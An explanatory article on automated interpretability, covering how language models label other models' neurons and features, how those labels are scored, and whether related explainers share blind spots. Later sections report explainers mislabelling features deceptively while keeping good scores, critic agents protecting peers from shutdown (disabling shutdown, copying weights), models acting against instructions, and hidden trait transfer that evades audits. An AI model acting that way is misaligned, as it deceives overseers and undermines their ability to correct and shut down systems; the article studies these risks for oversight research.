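# Automated interpretability: language models that explain the internals of their own model family

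## How one language model is used to explain another

Automated interpretability uses a language model to describe the internal workings of a neural network, usually another language model. It grew out of mechanistic interpretability, a field that studies the computations inside a network as well as the text it produces. The field exists because engineers design the training process but don't directly choose what the model learns. Training adjusts billions of numbers automatically, and nobody can look up afterwards what a given number is for. Researchers call the model under study the subject model and the model that writes the description the explainer. Often the same company built both, and in some recent work the explainer began as a copy of the subject. Whether people should trust such a closely related model to audit the subject depends on the details of the method.

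### The parts that need explaining

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens, and then a small network called a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) processes each token separately. A neuron is one unit in the middle of an MLP, and it produces one number, called its activation, for each token. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) counts a neuron as active when its activation is above zero. "Activation" also refers to the longer lists of numbers that whole layers produce.

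In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) imagine an easily explained neuron that has a large value at the word "blue" and almost none anywhere else. If forcing the value up also makes the model more likely to write about blue things, it is fair to say that the neuron stands for blue. Most neurons are harder to explain, because a single neuron often responds to several concepts with no visible connection, which researchers call polysemanticity. The leading hypothesis is that a model stores more concepts than it has neurons, so the concepts have to share neurons.

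Layers do not simply hand their results to the next layer. Each one adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, which holds one list of numbers per token. Leaving out a rescaling step, the total at the end of a two-layer model is

h₂ = h₀ + attention₁ + MLP₁ + attention₂ + MLP₂

where h₀ is the embedding, the list of numbers that stands for the token at the start. Take the word "bank". Its embedding is the same in a sentence about rivers and a sentence about loans. A few layers up, attention has had the chance to add something from the neighbouring words, and the two lists differ.

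Because single neurons make poor units, researchers now mostly look for features, directions in this space of lists that stand for one concept each. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network with two halves. The encoder turns an activation h into a much longer list z, and the decoder D tries to rebuild h from z. Training minimises

‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term penalises bad reconstruction. The second penalises the total size of the entries in z, which drives most of them to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two. Each entry of z is a candidate feature. In its commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic found a feature that activates on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Japanese, Chinese and Greek. However, according to a forum post, *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, most of the text that activates this feature has nothing to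 do with the bridge, and the label "Golden Gate Bridge" fits only the strongest activations.

A circuit is a set of components that work together on one task. A standard example is the circuit that continues a repeated sequence. Given the tokens A B C A B, a model should predict C. In a small model, two kinds of attention head (attention consists of several heads working in parallel) produce this prediction. A previous-token head copies information about each token to the position after it, so the position of C contains information about the first B. At the second B, an induction head uses that information to attend to C and raises the probability of predicting C next.

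To test whether a component causes a behaviour, researchers alter its activation. Ablation sets the activation to zero or to its average, while patching replaces it with the activation from a different run. For example, one could run the model on A B C A B and again on A B D A B, copy the induction head's output from the second run into the first, and see whether the prediction moves from C to D. The component's effect is the difference in some measure of performance between the normal run and the altered one. The results are seldom clear-cut. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains only 60 to 80 per cent of a behaviour's variance, partly because models have redundant pathways.

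Steering adds a chosen direction to the existing activation. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 a line of verse ending in "grab it", which the model normally rhymes with "rabbit". They added a direction meant to replace the rabbit with a mouse, only at the line break. When the steering was strong enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, though it worked only about half the time and some of the verses were garbled.

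### Why models took over the labelling

For years people did this work by eye. In the mid-2010s researchers went through the neurons of text networks one at a time and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line. Larger models have too many neurons for this. GPT-2 XL, the largest version of OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2, has 307,200, and a researcher who spent five minutes on each would need about thirteen working years. SAEs can have far more features than that. *Scaling Monosemanticity* describes SAEs with up to 34 million features on one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, which would take about 1,400 working years at the same pace.

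Earlier methods, such as training a small classifier to test whether activations carried information about grammatical gender, required a researcher to think of the property first. A language model shown the activations can propose a description that no researcher had thought of. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, were the first to do this at scale, using GPT-4 to write a description of every neuron in GPT-2 XL. Most of those descriptions scored poorly. OpenAI presented the method in its announcement as a step towards automating alignment research, because it expected better models to give better explanations. Under that plan, a lab's newest model is always the natural choice of explainer.

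### Three ways to produce an explanation

The oldest and still most common method is to show the explainer examples. Researchers run a large body of text through the subject model, record where a neuron or feature is most active, and paste those passages into a prompt. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), for example, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to explain the features of a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that reads several layers at once. For each feature, GPT-4o receives ten tokens with the highest activations and fifteen with none, each with five tokens of context on either side and special marks around the active text. The prompt limits the explanation to fewer than twenty words, rules out lists of possible explanations, and allows GPT-4o to ignore uninformative examples. The last two instructions make labels tidier, but they also tend to give a feature with two unrelated meanings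 a label that covers only one.

Examples of this kind show when a unit is active but not what effect it has. OpenAI's illustration is a neuron that activates on full stops. It might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might count sentences, and the same passages fit both explanations. The choice of passages also matters. Strongly activating text gives the explainer the clearest pattern, but weaker activations may follow a different one, as with the Golden Gate feature.

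When the explainer is an agent, it has tools and works in a loop, proposing an input, reading the resulting activation, and revising its guess. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) describes MAIA, a system that does this for models that process images. When a researcher asks what neuron 42 activates for, GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, can fetch the pictures that activate the neuron most, generate new ones, edit a picture to change some detail, and log each result before the next experiment. The advantage over reading examples is that experiments can show that a guess is wrong. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026), a coordinating model directs two others. One runs sets of prompts, sorted by category (French and German, for instance), through a model from Google's open Gemma family and picks out the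 SAE features that mark each category. The other explains those features.

The newest approach gives the explainer the activation itself instead of examples. Researchers take a list of numbers from the subject's residual stream and insert it into the explainer's input where a word's embedding would normally go. An explainer trained to describe the contents of such a list in ordinary sentences is called a verbalizer. In the natural language autoencoder (NLA) of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, a second model turns the description back into an activation. These methods describe what the subject represents at a single token, whereas a feature label covers a unit's behaviour across a whole body of text.

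All three began with neurons, features or single activations. Describing circuits automatically has been harder. In 2025 Feldhus and Kopf still called it an open challenge for arbitrary circuits, and the systems that Barez and colleagues cite for it date from 2026.

### How closely related are the two models?

Any model with good general abilities can read examples or run experiments, but a verbalizer has to interpret another network's raw numbers, and its similarity to that network seems to matter. Barez and colleagues report that developers of such explainers typically start from a copy of the model being explained because this usually works better than starting from a different model. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found more generally that a model explains features better the more similar it is to the model they come from. "Same family" is therefore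 too coarse a description, so the table separates four degrees of similarity.

| Relation of explainer to subject | Example | Described by |
|---|---|---|
| Same weights | A model with no extra training reports on a concept that researchers have injected into its activations | Barez and colleagues |
| Variant of the same base model | A copy of a Claude model, after further training, puts that Claude model's activations into words | Fraser-Taliente and colleagues |
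| Another model, usually a later one, from the same developer | GPT-4 labels the neurons of GPT-2 XL | Bills and colleagues |
| Unrelated model | GPT-4o labels SAE features of Meta's Llama-3.1 8B | Feldhus and Kopf |

Same-family explainers are those in the first three rows, and they differ a great deal. GPT-4 and GPT-2 XL share little beyond their maker and a general type of design. Atkinson and Feucht give GPT-2 XL 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, and cite an outside estimate of about 1.75 trillion for GPT-4, more than a thousand times as many. The two models were released four years apart. The Claude verbalizer has the same architecture as its subject and started from the same weights. It is therefore the case to examine for a model's special insight into its own activations, or special blind spot, if any exists. GPT-4's labels for GPT-2 are almost irrelevant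 to that question.

Some pairs fall between the rows. In one study that Feldhus and Kopf list, the explainers were Llama-3.1 70B and Claude Sonnet 3.5, and the subjects included Llama-3.1 8B. The two Llama models were released together and differ mainly in size, so they are much more closely related than GPT-4 and GPT-2, although neither is a copy of the other. More than one model can also contribute to an explainer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a plain copy of the subject as the Claude verbalizer, it produced nonsense because it had never received a mid-layer activation as input. They first trained it on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, and the style of those summaries persisted to the end of training. Two Claude models therefore contributed to the verbalizer for Opus 4.6.

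### Who checks the explanation?

At this scale, a model usually tests the descriptions too. Bills and colleagues used a simulator, a model that sees only the explanation and some text and predicts how active the neuron will be at each token. The explanation score measures how well those predictions match the real activations. GPT-4 served as both explainer and simulator. The test is not circular, because the real activations come from GPT-2 and don't depend on GPT-4, but the score does depend on how the simulator reads the explanation. If GPT-4 writes "legal language" and relies on an unstated sense of what counts as legal, a second copy of GPT-4 is likely to interpret the phrase the same way, but a human reader may not. Feldhus and Kopf raise a related worry, that a high score may reflect the simulator's skill at matching patterns rather than a good description. The first worry is eased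 somewhat by a check that Atkinson and Feucht mention, in which the OpenAI team found that human judges preferred the higher-scoring explanations.

The relationship is closer with the Claude verbalizer, because the second model, the reconstructor, also begins as a copy of the subject and the two train together, each adapting to the other. The target is again a real activation. But the text passed between the two models only has to work for them, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the training objective requires it to be readable or related in meaning to the activation.

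The model that checks an explanation can come from a different family than the model being explained. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) compares a model's explanations of its own answers with explanations of the same answers by models from other families. Models from outside the families of both the subject and the explainer then try to predict the subject's behaviour from those explanations. The explanations concern answers rather than activations, but the same method would carry over to neuron labels fairly easily, because a simulator needs only the explanation and some text. Using an outside model as a reconstructor would be harder, because it would have to learn to produce activations in the subject's format, which a copy of the subject does from the start.

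## Reasons to trust or distrust an explainer from the same family

Finding an outside model to write or check explanations takes extra work, and whether that work is worthwhile depends on how an explainer's relationship to the subject affects its explanations. An explainer from the same family may be better informed, because it represents concepts in much the same way as the subject. It may also have the same blind spots, because it learned from much the same data through much the same training. And it may describe the subject too kindly if it expects a bad finding to have consequences for itself or for a related model. Only this kind of bias requires something like a motive. The other two arguments would hold even if the explainer had no information about which model it was describing.

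The arguments make different predictions, so experiments can tell them apart.

| Argument | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Better informed | Explanations improve as the explainer gets more similar to the subject, above all when it reads raw activations | An unrelated model of equal general ability does just as well |
| Shared blind spots | The explainer overlooks the mistakes it would make itself, and other related auditors overlook the same ones | Related auditors' misses overlap no more than those of unrelated auditors |
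| Partiality | Errors lean in the subject's favour, and lean further when a bad finding has consequences | Errors stay the same whatever the explainer learns about the stakes |

An explainer from the same family could be more accurate on average than any explainer from outside it and still miss the particular faults an auditor is looking for.

### What closely related models have in common

An explainer from the subject's own family may be better informed because of how networks store concepts. Training begins from random weights, which partly determine the direction that represents each concept. Two models trained separately may both have a feature for legal language, but the lists of numbers that represent it won't match. A copy of the subject begins with the same directions, so it has much less to learn before it can read the subject's activations. Barez and colleagues list a strong version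 of this idea among the field's core hypotheses. This hypothesis, called privileged access, holds that a model can learn to explain its own internals better than another model can. Researchers test it by having different explainers describe the same internals. The case for a relative is much weaker when the explainer only reads marked passages.

Some indirect evidence comes from subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through data unrelated to the trait. Cloud and colleagues described the effect in 2025, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) summarises the procedure. Researchers prompt a teacher model to love cats and have it continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They discard any output that contains anything besides numbers, train a student model on the rest, and ask the student for its favourite animal. Sometimes the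 student has picked up the love of cats. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and also in Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba.

*Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (Madl, 2026) describes an earlier analysis that ties subliminal learning to how closely teacher and student are related. If the two start from the same weights, a small training step on any of the teacher's outputs either moves the student towards the teacher or leaves it no closer. The analysis does not establish this for models with different starting weights.

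Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, measured how much each kind of relatedness matters. They worked mainly with small research models from the Pythia family, whose developers released versions that differ only in starting weights or training data order. For each student, they also trained controls on numbers from an unbiased model. The table shows the share of students that were more likely to name the target animal than any control, and the typical increase in probability among those students.

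| Relation of teacher to student | Students above every control | Median rise among them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different size (160 and 410 million parameters) | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

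In every row the count was more than three times what chance could plausibly explain. So transfer can happen without shared weights, contrary to what earlier work had suggested, but it is much weaker. Even two models with the same random initialization diverge once they see their data in a different order. In OLMo, another family of open models, students built on the same model as their teacher rose by a median of 9.6 points, and all the others by between 2 and 3.5. If large commercial models behave the same way, transfer from a company's current model to its next one, trained from scratch, would be about as weak as between distantly related models.

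Part of the effect comes from how often each number occurs in the teacher's output. Tang and colleagues built artificial sequences that kept only these frequencies, and the sequences still produced 40 to 92 per cent of the transfer in Pythia and 5 to 36 per cent in OLMo. An outsider who thought to count the numbers could have found that part of the signal.

Researchers disagree about how robust this effect is. Nief and colleagues call it an artefact of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged, and they found that it vanished when they fine-tuned all the weights. Tang and colleagues found transfer with full fine-tuning, though in a model with only 160 million parameters. Nief and colleagues also found that the trait often appeared only in contexts familiar from training. In one setting, a Qwen student mentioned wolves in 50.4 per cent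 of its answers when tested with the same system prompt used in training, and in 12.9 per cent with no system prompt. The untrained model's rate was 8.9 per cent.

Madl's results suggest that different traits pass from a teacher model to a student model in different ways. A preference for a single word can pass between language models that share no starting weights, because separately trained models arrange their vocabularies in similar ways. When Madl removed a company's name entirely from the training signal, the student's probability of producing that name still rose to 0.40 on average, roughly 2,500 times its earlier value. Sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users whether or not they are right, depended mainly on the network's inner layers. The student acquired about 63 per cent of the teacher's sycophancy effect, and none of the four audits Madl tried detected it.

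These experiments train students on a teacher's outputs and involve no explaining. They lend some support to the idea that having similar weights helps one model pick up information from another, but they also give reasons for caution. For instance, the text passed between a verbalizer and its reconstructor could carry information that no human reader would notice. Researchers can check for this by rewriting the text with the same meaning and seeing whether the reconstruction gets worse. An explainer that learns from another model's writing could also pick up that model's traits. This could have happened to the Claude verbalizer, whose early training used summaries by Opus 4.5, but the evidence is far too weak to suppose that it did.

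### When two auditors miss the same fault

An explainer that is a copy of the subject has the subject's traits without needing to acquire them, but it also has the subject's mistaken beliefs. Suppose the subject believes a set of invented quotations is genuine, and one of its features activates on both these and real quotations. An explainer with the same belief will label the feature "genuine quotations". A simulator from the same family will then predict the activations well, so the label will score highly and the mistake will go undetected.

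The usual remedy is a second auditor, but it only helps if it catches what the first one misses. Let each auditor miss a given fault with probability p. If their misses are independent, both miss it with probability p². If the misses have correlation r, the covariance between them is r·p(1 − p), and this adds to the independent case:

P(both miss) = p² + r·p(1 − p)

Suppose two auditors each miss 10 per cent of faults (p = 0.1), and r is the correlation between their misses. Both miss a given fault 1 per cent of the time if r = 0, 5.5 per cent if r = 0.5, and 10 per cent if r = 1, in which case the second auditor adds nothing. At r = 0.5, the second auditor has a 55 per cent chance of missing a fault that the first missed, compared with 10 per cent for faults overall.

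This problem remains even with better auditors. If each auditor misses one fault in a hundred, two independent auditors would both miss the same fault about once in 10,000 cases. With r = 0.5, they both miss it about once in 200, some fifty times as often. For small p the formula is close to r·p, so the correlation matters more as the auditors improve.

A rather poor explainer from another family can be a better second auditor than a well-informed one from the same family. If two auditors from the same family each miss 10 per cent of faults, and their misses correlate at r = 0.5, together they miss 5.5 per cent. Replacing the second with a fully independent auditor that misses 55 per cent of faults would give the same result. A real explainer from another family won't be fully independent, so it would have to miss fewer than 55 per cent to do as well.

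To use the formula one has to estimate r, and raw agreement between two models is a bad guide to it. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from an existing measure called error consistency, which corrects for this:

k = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the share of cases in which both models are right or both are wrong, and c_exp is the share expected from independent models with the same accuracies. Two independent models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will both be right or both be wrong in 82 per cent of cases by chance. If the observed share is 91 per cent, then k = 0.09/0.18 = 0.5. When both models have the same error rate, k equals r. One could therefore measure the correlation between two explainers by giving both the same set of features with known faults. The studies of model overlap described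 below used other tasks.

### How often models make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, collected answers from 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on HELM, a public leaderboard run from Stanford. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, against the one third expected if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, the average was 42.3 per cent, against 12.7 per cent expected at random.

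Random choice is a low baseline for agreement, because some wrong options are more tempting than others and any two test-takers will tend to choose the same ones. If the answer key contains mistakes, good models will also agree on correct answers that the key marks wrong. The figures describe which wrong answer the models chose when both failed, not the chance that both fail, so they can't be used as r.

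Comparisons between pairs of models are more useful. On the Hugging Face data, a shared developer went with 6.6 more points of agreement and a shared architecture with 7.6 more. On HELM, a shared developer went with 2.2 more points. On a third task, in which 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, the difference for a shared developer was too small to be reliable. The effects on Hugging Face and HELM are real but small next to average agreement of 42 or 60 points. On HELM, a rise of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy went with about 5.5 more points, a larger effect than a shared developer had. Public information about developers can also mislead. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, but Kim and colleagues found no announced connection between them.

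Goel and colleagues found the same trend with a better measure. Their score, CAPA, extends error consistency by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and by using the probability each model gives to each option. They sorted 130 models into five accuracy bands and compared each model only with models from other developers in the same band. Mistakes overlapped more in the more accurate bands. A lab that picks the strongest available models as auditors, from whatever company, is therefore probably picking from the least independent group.

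The evidence from forecasting is even more worrying. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three models from three companies (GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini) made predictions on 568 questions, and their errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 typically for human forecasters. Dropping the questions that might have leaked into the training data made no real difference. Some of this correlation is unavoidable because all three models forecast the same outcomes, and an event that surprises one good forecaster tends to surprise the others. The correlations also describe the size and direction of forecast errors, whereas an auditor's miss is a yes-or-no event, so they don't belong in the formula either.

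All of this evidence concerns outputs. Goel and colleagues defend studying outputs by citing the argument that networks with similar internal mechanisms make similar mistakes, and Kim and colleagues mention work that finds similar activations at similar depths across different networks. If similar internals explain the shared mistakes, they give an explainer from the same family both the blind spots it shares with the subject model and its better information about that model. As models from different developers come to represent things more alike, that explainer's advantage should shrink, and an outside explainer should become less independent. It is uncertain how much of this applies to feature labels. A label can be partly right in many ways, unlike an answer to a multiple-choice question, and noticing that a feature is odd is a different skill from answering a physics question. Still,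 models that share so many factual errors probably also share some errors in describing text.

### Models as judges of their relatives

Many evaluations use one model to judge the answers of others. In 2024 Panickssery and colleagues reported that judges favour their own text. Some leaderboards leave the judge's own answers out of the ranking to solve this problem, and Goel and colleagues tested whether that works.

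One study put 8,707 hard questions from 14 fields to 39 models, once with answer options and once without. The multiple-choice answers showed how accurate each model was and how much its mistakes overlapped with each judge's. Nine judge models then marked the free-text answers right or wrong without an answer key. Judges accepted more answers from models whose mistakes overlapped more with their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accuracy explains some of this, since good models resemble good judges and deserve better marks. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65 depending on the judge, and statistically significant for all nine. For example, the largest Qwen2.5 model accepted 71 per cent of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67 per cent of those from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, although Qwen2.5-7B had scored 41 per cent on the multiple-choice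 version and the Llama model 51 per cent.

Goel and colleagues call this affinity bias, after the tendency of human recruiters to prefer candidates like themselves. A mechanism simpler than favouritism produces the same pattern. A judge without an answer key can only compare an answer with the one it would have given, so it accepts a wrong answer whenever it would have made the same mistake. Kim and colleagues explain their results this way. Their judges gave too much credit to models less accurate than themselves, particularly models from the same company, and too little credit to more accurate models. Favouritism towards a developer's models would not explain why the judges underrated more accurate ones.

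This is perhaps the closest existing analogue to an explainer that reviews a model from its own family, and shared blind spots account for it without any motive. It also suggests a problem for explainers weaker than their subjects. If the subject has a correct concept that the explainer lacks, the explainer may describe the feature as noise, much as a weaker judge marks a right answer wrong. This is a reason to use the strongest available model, even though strong models' mistakes overlap the most. That overlap is also a drawback in training. In another of Goel and colleagues' experiments, strong models trained on a weaker model's labels improved more when the two made different mistakes.

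### Would an explainer protect a relative?

Partiality can affect an explanation only if the explainer has some idea of which model it is describing, expects a bad finding to have consequences, and can distort the explanation without ruining its score. On the last point, Lermen, Dziemian and Pérez-Campanero Antolín (2025), in *Deceptive Automated Interpretability*, found that explainers told to mislabel features could do so while keeping good scores. The first two conditions are harder to establish because they concern what a model does without instructions.

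The closest evidence comes from experiments by Potter and colleagues (2026), who tested whether models resist the shutdown of other AI agents. *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a replication of that work, describes the set-up. In one task, a critic agent scores twenty deliberately bad outputs from a peer agent, and a score below a threshold leads to the peer's shutdown. The critic can also see a record of how well the two have worked together, with a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of ten. In other tasks, the critic can disable the shutdown mechanism or copy the peer's weights to another server.

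The replication covered five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Critics favoured the peer in their evaluations even when the record was poor, and favoured it more when the record was good. About fifty runs per condition were enough to confirm the direction of the effect but not its size, and the rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed from those in the original study by more than twenty percentage points.

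The replication added a comparison with people. For four models, it replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would lose their job, and kept everything else the same. The critics protected the human about as much as they had protected the AI agent, with no significant difference. This is evidence against a special loyalty to other AI systems, although samples of this size could hide a modest one. The replication did not vary whether the critic and its peer came from the same developer or base model, so it did not test whether models are more loyal to members of their own family.

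An ordinary labelling task also lacks most of what produced the effect, since a prompt with marked passages and a word limit need not mention a peer, a shared history or a threat. The worry is more serious for agents that run experiments over many steps, because they may see much more about the model they are studying and the purpose of the work. In 99 per cent of the transcripts in which Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, acted against its instructions, its written reasoning acknowledged the conflict and offered a justification (GPT-4.1-mini sorted the transcripts). An explainer that skewed its labels for similar reasons might also reveal this in its reasoning, provided it writes that reasoning out before answering.

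Researchers could test an explainer for partiality fairly easily by giving it the same features under two descriptions. One would say that the features come from a closely related model, which the developer will withdraw if the labels reveal a serious fault. The other would say that they come from an unrelated model that the labels will not affect. A partial explainer would write milder labels under the first description, whereas one that only shared the subject's blind spots would make the same mistakes under both.

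## Scoring explanations by how well they predict activations

Tests for partiality or shared blind spots depend on knowing whether an explanation is right, but researchers have no set of known correct explanations for the neurons of a real language model. They usually test an explanation by how well it predicts activations, and most of their scores are variations on the procedure that Bills and colleagues introduced in 2023.

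### Explain, simulate and score

The OpenAI team ran 60,000 random 64-token excerpts from GPT-2 XL's training data through the model and picked out the five excerpts with the highest activations for each neuron. GPT-4 received these as a list with one token per line, followed by the token's activation on a scale from 0 to 10. It then wrote a short description of what the neuron responds to.

A second copy of GPT-4, the simulator, then predicted the neuron's activation at each token of new excerpts, also on a scale from 0 to 10. The team multiplied each number on the scale by the probability GPT-4 gave it and added up the results, rather than taking the most likely number. If GPT-4 gives 8 a probability of 0.5, 6 a probability of 0.3 and 0 a probability of 0.2, the simulated activation is 4 + 1.8 + 0 = 5.8.

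The explanation score is the correlation between the real activations a and the simulated activations s:

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(sᵢ − s̄) / √( Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² )

Here ā and s̄ are the averages over all the tokens. A score of 1 means that the two sets of numbers rise and fall together exactly, and a score near 0 means that the explanation is no help in predicting the neuron. Take an invented neuron and a text of five tokens:

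| | The | old | judge | wore | robes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 2 | |
| Simulated from "people who work in a court" | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.97 |
| Simulated from "words that describe a person" | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.53 |

The real activations and those simulated from the court explanation both average 2. Subtracting the average leaves −2, −2, 6, −2, 0 for the real activations and −2, −2, 8, −2, −2 for the simulated ones. The products of matching entries add up to 60 and the squares to 48 and 80, so r = 60/√(48 × 80) = 0.97. With the broader explanation, the simulator also predicts activity at "old". The simulated average rises to 4, the products add up to 40 and the simulated squares to 120, so r = 40/√(48 × 120) = 0.53.

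The court explanation misses the activation at "robes" completely and still scores 0.97. Strong activations dominate the sum, so an explanation that covers only a neuron's strongest use loses little of its score. A simulator that interpreted "people who work in a court" loosely might predict 2.5 at "robes", and the same explanation would then score a perfect 1.

### GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2

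More than 1,000 of the 307,200 explanations, or about one in 300, scored 0.8 or higher. A correlation of 0.8 means that the simulated activations account for about 64 per cent (0.8 squared) of the variance in the real ones on the test excerpts. OpenAI said that most of these well-explained neurons were not very interesting, and that there were many interesting neurons GPT-4 had failed to make sense of.

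In *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023) reran the pipeline on randomly chosen neurons, which gives a better idea of the typical neuron. They drew ten from each of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers and had GPT-4 explain them using OpenAI's prompt. The average score was 0.12, which corresponds to about 1.5 per cent of the variance. The thousand best-scoring neurons in OpenAI's data were mostly in the early layers.

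Scores rose with the ability of the explainer, and when GPT-4 proposed possible counterexamples and revised its explanation after seeing the activations on them. Scores fell as the subject model got bigger. Atkinson and Feucht write that they "plummet", and OpenAI suggested that later layers may be harder to explain. This is discouraging for auditing large commercial models, because GPT-2 XL is tiny by comparison and GPT-4 already explained most of its neurons poorly.

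GPT-4 both wrote and graded these explanations, so the scores could have favored its own phrasing. But explanations that OpenAI collected from people scored higher than GPT-4's, which suggests that any such advantage was limited. A smaller advantage is still possible, since the human explanations might have led by more with a different simulator.

Lee and colleagues had to use a weaker OpenAI model, GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct, as the simulator instead of GPT-4, because OpenAI's API did not provide the probabilities that GPT-4 gives to each token. On neurons that had scored above 0.35 in OpenAI's own test, GPT-4's new explanations averaged only 0.23. The simulator was weaker, OpenAI had put its explanations through extra rounds of refinement, and neurons picked for a high score on one noisy test tend to do worse on the next, so the lower average doesn't show that the original scores were inflated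 by similarities between models in the same family.

Another comparison in the same work suggests more strongly that a grader may find the phrasing of a closely related model easier to interpret. Lee and colleagues also used GPT-3.5 as the explainer, with a simpler prompt that showed the plain text followed by a list of the most active words. On the more interpretable neurons, its explanations averaged 0.29, against 0.23 for GPT-4 with the same prompt. But five of the researchers, who did not know which prompt had produced which explanation, rated GPT-4's slightly higher (4.40 out of 5 against 4.31). The evidence is weak, because the two explainers worked on different samples of neurons and tied at 0.12 on completely random neurons.

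An explanation can fit the passages a person sees and still poorly describe the rest of the neuron's behavior. People who saw a neuron's most active passages gave GPT-4's explanations more than 4 out of 5, but the same kind of explanation predicted activations with a correlation of about 0.23. OpenAI warned that even high-scoring explanations describe only a correlation and could fail on unfamiliar kinds of text.

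### Cheaper scores for sparse autoencoder features

Researchers soon turned from neurons to SAE features. An SAE feature is inactive on almost all text, so predicting its activations mostly means deciding whether it is on or off. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, therefore treat an explanation as a classifier that should separate text on which the feature is active from text on which it is not. Their main explainer was Meta's Llama-3.1 70B, which was given 40 marked passages of 32 tokens for each feature. The features came from Llama-3.1 8B and Google's Gemma 2 9B.

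In detection scoring, a grader model receives an explanation and five passages in random order, and labels each passage 1 if the feature should be active anywhere in it and 0 if not. In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the grader judges whether the right tokens are marked. Each feature is tested on 100 passages where it is active, spread evenly from its weakest activations to its strongest, and 100 where it is inactive. If the grader is right about 80 of the active passages and 70 of the inactive ones, the score is 150/200 = 0.75, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

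For a Gemma SAE with 131,000 features, the median feature scored 0.74 on detection and 0.76 on fuzzing, while random explanations scored 0.51 on both. These scores can't be compared directly with a correlation of 0.12, because the feature is active in half of the test passages, whereas in ordinary text it might be active in one passage in a thousand. Suppose the grader is right about 75 per cent of active passages and 75 per cent of inactive ones. In 100,000 ordinary passages, it would correctly flag 75 of the 100 active ones and wrongly flag 24,975 others, so only 0.3 per cent of the flagged passages would contain the feature. An auditor who relied on such a label would think the feature responds to far more text than it does.

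The main advantage of detection and fuzzing is that they are cheaper than simulation. With Llama-3.1 70B as the grader, scoring 100,000 features costs about $590 by detection and about $680 by fuzzing. Simulation costs $3,600 in a fast version that predicts a whole passage at once, and $18,700 when the simulator goes token by token. The fast version requires the same hidden probabilities that Lee and colleagues could not get from GPT-4, so closed models can only be used as simulators with the slow version, which costs $219,100 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

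Even the cheap scores cost more than writing the explanations, so a lab on a fixed budget can produce far more explanations than it can check. Paulo and colleagues put the cost of explaining a million features at $200, while detection for them would cost about $5,900. At these prices, scoring the 34 million features of Anthropic's largest SAE on Claude 3 Sonnet would cost about $200,000 with detection and more than $6 million with token-by-token simulation.

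The same label can score high by one method and low by another. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature labelled as verbs that link a subject to additional information. The label scored 0.9 on fuzzing, because the grader could easily tell whether the marked word was a linking verb, but 0.43 on detection, because such verbs occur in nearly every passage. Another label, for web addresses that contain a query, scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation, because the grader recognised the addresses but could not predict which parts of them would activate the feature. When people rated 81 explanations, their ratings correlated at 0.69 with fuzzing scores, 0.60 with simulation scores and 0.59 with detection scores.

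The choice of passages for the explainer also matters. When the explainer was given only the passages that most strongly activated one feature, it wrote a label about buffers, in the sense of things that separate or protect, which scored 0.74 on detection. When it was given passages from the whole range of activations, its label also covered "buff" and the television character Buffy, and scored 0.93. But for a feature about food, the strongest passages worked better. They led to a label about meals and leftovers that scored 0.89, while the mixed passages led to a vague label about prepositions and articles that scored 0.54.

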